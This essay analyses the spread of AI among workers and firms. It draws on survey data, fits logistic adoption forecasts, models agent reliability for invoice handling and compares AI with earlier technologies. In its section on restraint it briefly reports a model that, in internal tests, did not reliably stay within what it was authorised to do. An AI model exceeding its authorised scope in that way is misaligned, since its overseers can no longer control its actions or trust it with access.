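By this measure, AI took about seven years to reach 45% of workers, roughly as long as the internet, while computers took sixteen. But GPT-2 was an early model that mostly interested researchers, and hardly anyone used it to do their job. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, AI took about three and a half years. That comparison seems fairer, and it shows AI spreading among workers faster than the internet did. But this growth may not last. The share of workers using the internet was still 42% in 2003.

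Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that 41% of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025 but only 12% used it daily, up by about a third from a year earlier. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used the same tracker to argue that growth had stalled, citing daily use of 12.1% in August 2024 and 12.6% a year later. Daily use grew so much faster from November to November than from August to August that the quarterly figures must vary a good deal.

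American figures are also an unreliable guide to AI use in poorer countries. Appel and colleagues compared each country's share of the use of Anthropic's Claude with its share of the world's working-age people. Singapore's share of use was about 4.6 times its share of working-age people, while India's was only about a quarter of its share.

### Why surveys of firms disagree

The Census Bureau surveys a sample of 1.2 million American businesses in rotation. According to Esposito and Zhang, the share using AI in any business function rose from 17% in November 2025 to 24% in October 2026. Firms have been fairly good at predicting their own use. Between December and May, 20–23% expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

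Other surveys give much higher figures, even for small businesses, which the Census Bureau finds are less likely to use AI than large ones. A US Chamber of Commerce survey found that 66% of small businesses use it, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 74% use it at least occasionally. In a Goldman Sachs survey, the figure was 86%, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Goldman surveyed people who had been through its training programme for small businesses, and owners who sign up for training are probably keener on new tools than most.

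Allen compared the Census figure of 18% for the end of 2025 with 78% from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which weights each firm by its number of employees. Fewer than 1% of American firms have 250 or more employees, but those firms employ 56% of workers and use AI the most, so the weighting raises the Atlanta figure. Allen thought such differences in sampling and units were likely the main reason for the gap.

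The Census Bureau's later working paper suggests that weighting explains only a small part of the gap. When the Bureau's researchers weighted their own data by employment, the share rose from 18% to 32%, which accounts for about 14 of the 60 percentage points. Most of the rest must come from differences in the questions, the sample and the people who answer.

The wording of the question clearly affects how many firms report using AI. Until the autumn of 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", and in October 10% said yes. In November it began asking about any business function, and the share rose to 17%. The Atlanta survey goes to senior executives, who may know more about what their firm does than whoever fills in the Census form, but may also feel pressure to report that they are using AI.

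The Census figure is the best available measure of the share of American businesses that use AI. In late 2025, when the old Census question showed a small decline, Mint claimed that adoption had stalled. The share under the new question has since risen by about 40%.

### How deeply firms use it, and what they get for it

A firm counts as a user in the Census survey even if it only uses AI to write advertisements. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Only 2% of firms said AI had reduced their employment. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 18% of the businesses using AI had fully integrated it into their core operations. Half of workers at small businesses use AI, according to MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, but only 6% of those users said they automate whole workflows with little human involvement.

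Appel and colleagues found that 77% of business use of Claude through its programming interface was automation, in which the customer hands over a task instead of working through it with the model. These firms had programmers who had connected Claude to their own software, so the figure describes the most advanced users rather than typical ones. Large companies are moving in the same direction. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier.

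Most firms have not reported gains in profit or productivity from AI. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of firms reported any effect on operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a separate survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which 69% of firms used AI but 89% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The average gain in sales per employee was 0.29%. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. They used it for an average of an hour and a half a week themselves, and 28% never used it.

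Low hours of use would explain much of this. Narayanan's slides put AI's share of American work hours at 0.5–3.5% in 2024, when about 40% of adults used generative AI, and its effect on labour productivity at less than one percentage point. The AI Futures Project objects that hours are a poor measure of importance, since one short session could shape a government's tariff policy. A single session can matter that much, but an economy's output depends on millions of ordinary tasks.

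Programming is where AI has spread furthest, and even there much of the gain disappears before it reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose coding makes up a share a of the work behind a release, becomes 2.8 times as fast, and the rest of the work takes as long as before. The number of releases then grows by a factor of

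1/(1 − a + a/2.8)

This comes to 1.3 if a is about 36%. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%, because testing, design and approval would take as long as they do now. Real projects are more complicated than this, and 180% was the largest effect, but the lesson is similar to that of the Taftville mill, which kept its old shafts when it installed a new motor.

Employment statistics can't yet show whether AI is having a large but gradual effect or hardly any. Esposito and Zhang found that, up to March 2026, industries more exposed to language models had neither lost nor created noticeably more jobs than others. In their model, a sudden 50% gain in AI efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6%, a drop the data rule out. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours fall by only about a quarter of a percent before recovering, too little to detect.

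Studies have also found that 10–20% more new firms appeared in industries where AI can help founders. New firms have no old routines to replace, just as a manufacturer without a factory had no old shafts to replace. Spreading a technology through new firms also takes time. After computers arrived, American firms founded in 1978 or later did not reach 42% of payroll until 1998.

### A forecast in three steps

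A firm can hand a task to AI once AI does it reliably and at an acceptable price. The date by which half of firms have handed over a given task is then

T = max(t_reliable, t_cheap) + t_adoption

where the first two terms are dates and the last is a number of years. Forecasts often skip the last step. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. According to the report, the later date is for something that needs economic deployment as well as capability. The 69-year gap is weak evidence about adoption, though, because the later date had been 2164 in a survey only a year earlier.

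For adoption, the usual assumption is an S-shaped logistic curve:

s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₅₀)))

Here s is the share of firms using AI, t₅₀ is the date when it reaches 50%, and r sets the pace. On this curve ln(s/(1 − s)) rises in a straight line with slope r, so two data points are enough to draw it. The Census share was 18% in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The logarithm rose from −1.52 to −1.27 in those eight months, so r is about 0.38 a year. The logarithm is zero when the share is 50%. At this rate, it would take another 3.4 years to get there, so half of firms would be using AI by late 2029.

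The date moves a lot when the inputs change a little:

- With 17% in November 2025 and 24% in October 2026, it is spring 2029.
- Rounding alone could move the original estimate to anywhere between early 2029 and early 2031, since 18% might be 17.5% or 18.5%.
- If only 60% of firms ever find a use for AI, the date is spring 2031, and if only 40% do, it never comes.

A longer record helps to judge the pace. The same calculation for other technologies gives these results:

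| What spread | Readings | r per year | Years from 5% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI in firms, old Census question** | 3.7% in 2023, 10% in 2025 | 0.51 | 6 |
| **AI in firms, new Census question** | 18% in 2025, 22% in 2026 | 0.38 | 8 |
| **Internet among workers** | 16% in 1997, 42% in 2001 | 0.33 | 9 |
| **Electricity's share of factory power** | 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 | 0.12 | 24 |
| **Computers among workers** | 25% in 1984, 46% in 1993 | 0.10 | 28 |

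AI is spreading among firms about as fast as the internet did, and at least three times as fast as electricity or computers. But the comparison favors AI, because electricity's share of factory power measures how much of the work it did, while the Census survey counts firms that use AI for anything at all.

The forecast for a more demanding use is quite different. Suppose an AI agent handles a supplier's invoice in 20 steps and gets each one right 98% of the time. It completes only 67% of invoices without a mistake (0.98²⁰). To complete 99%, its error rate per step must fall from 2% to 0.05%, a factor of 40. Starting from the end of 2026, that would take 5.3 years if the error rate halves every year, or 2.7 years if it halves every six months.

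Cost is a smaller problem than reliability. An agent that now costs twice as much as a clerk would cost the same in about 16 months if prices fell 40% a year, the rate Zhu found for tokens, or in about five months at the faster rate Gundlach and colleagues found. In both cases, the agent would match the clerk's cost before it became reliable. Appel and colleagues also found that businesses using Claude were not very sensitive to price, and that the most common tasks tended to be the more expensive ones.

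If one firm in twenty adopts the agent as soon as it is ready, half of firms will be using it by these dates:

| Assumptions | Agent ready | Half of firms use it |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks every invoice; adoption at the Census pace (r = 0.38) | End of 2026 | Late 2034 |
| No checking; errors halve every six months; twice the Census pace | Late 2029 | Mid-2033 |
| No checking; errors halve every six months; Census pace | Late 2029 | Mid-2037 |
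| No checking; errors halve every year; Census pace | Spring 2032 | Early 2040 |
| No checking; errors halve every year; electricity's pace | Spring 2032 | Mid-2056 |

The error rates are invented, so the dates matter less than how much they change when the assumptions change. In every row, adoption takes longer than making the agent reliable. Faster technical progress brings the date forward by less than three years, while doubling the pace of adoption brings it forward by about four. So a forecaster who expects AI to transform most firms by 2030 has to explain why firms will adopt it much faster than they adopted the internet. The best candidate explanation is that AI will help with its own installation, but the surveys show no clear sign of this yet.

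### Restraint by companies, customers and voters

None of these dates allows for a decision to wait. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

This is a clearer case of temptation than most of those AI Impacts studied, because OpenAI itself would have earned the revenue. But it is weak evidence of lasting restraint, because the decision is recent and the company can reverse it. The decision also does little to slow the spread of AI in the near term. Most American firms don't yet use AI, and most that do use it in only a few business functions. Withholding a better model doesn't stop any of them from using existing models more widely. In the invoice example,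 withholding a model delays when the agent is ready, and a year's delay there pushes the final date back by about a year.

Public opposition could have a larger effect, because it can slow adoption or limit how far it goes. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, thinks AI is in the first five years of a 50-year diffusion and has brought most people few tangible benefits. He expects it to become as fundamental as electricity for knowledge work, which he puts at roughly half of the American economy, while the other half sees little improvement. He worries that the resulting backlash could hold AI back, as public opposition did American nuclear power. Nuclear power shows that such a reaction can last for decades. Opponents can fight a data centre, like a reactor, as one large, visible site, but the use of AI is harder to block because much of it happens on ordinary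 office computers.

Some workers and customers are also hesitant about AI. Nearly half of the small-business workers in MHL News's report named privacy or security as a barrier. In PYMNTS's survey, 23% of small businesses said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work.

### Which cases fit software agents and which fit robots

Software agents have most in common with electric motors and office computers. Firms can buy agents now, they work at almost any scale, and most of the benefit probably depends on reorganising work around them. Agents should spread faster than motors did, because firms don't need a new building to use them and can try one in an afternoon. Supersonic airliners and cultured meat are poor guides, since their main problem was cost, which is unlikely to be the main problem for agents.

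Robots are more like driverless cars, because somebody has to manufacture, maintain and insure each one, and a robot that works in one building may need testing in the next. The AI Futures Project accepts that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where firms must build robots and refit factories, but expects AI to help overcome them. AI may well speed up design and paperwork, but it can do less to shorten the time needed to build factories and find out how often a machine injures someone. Small, standard robots could still get cheaper as solar panels did, provided that early buyers find them useful enough to pay a high price.

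The harm a mistake could do may affect how fast an AI is adopted as much as whether it has a body. An agent that prescribes drugs or moves large sums of money needs almost as much proof of safety as a driverless car, even though it is only software. A robot that carries boxes inside a fenced-off part of a warehouse can fail fairly often without hurting anyone, so its owner can put it to work sooner and learn from its failures.
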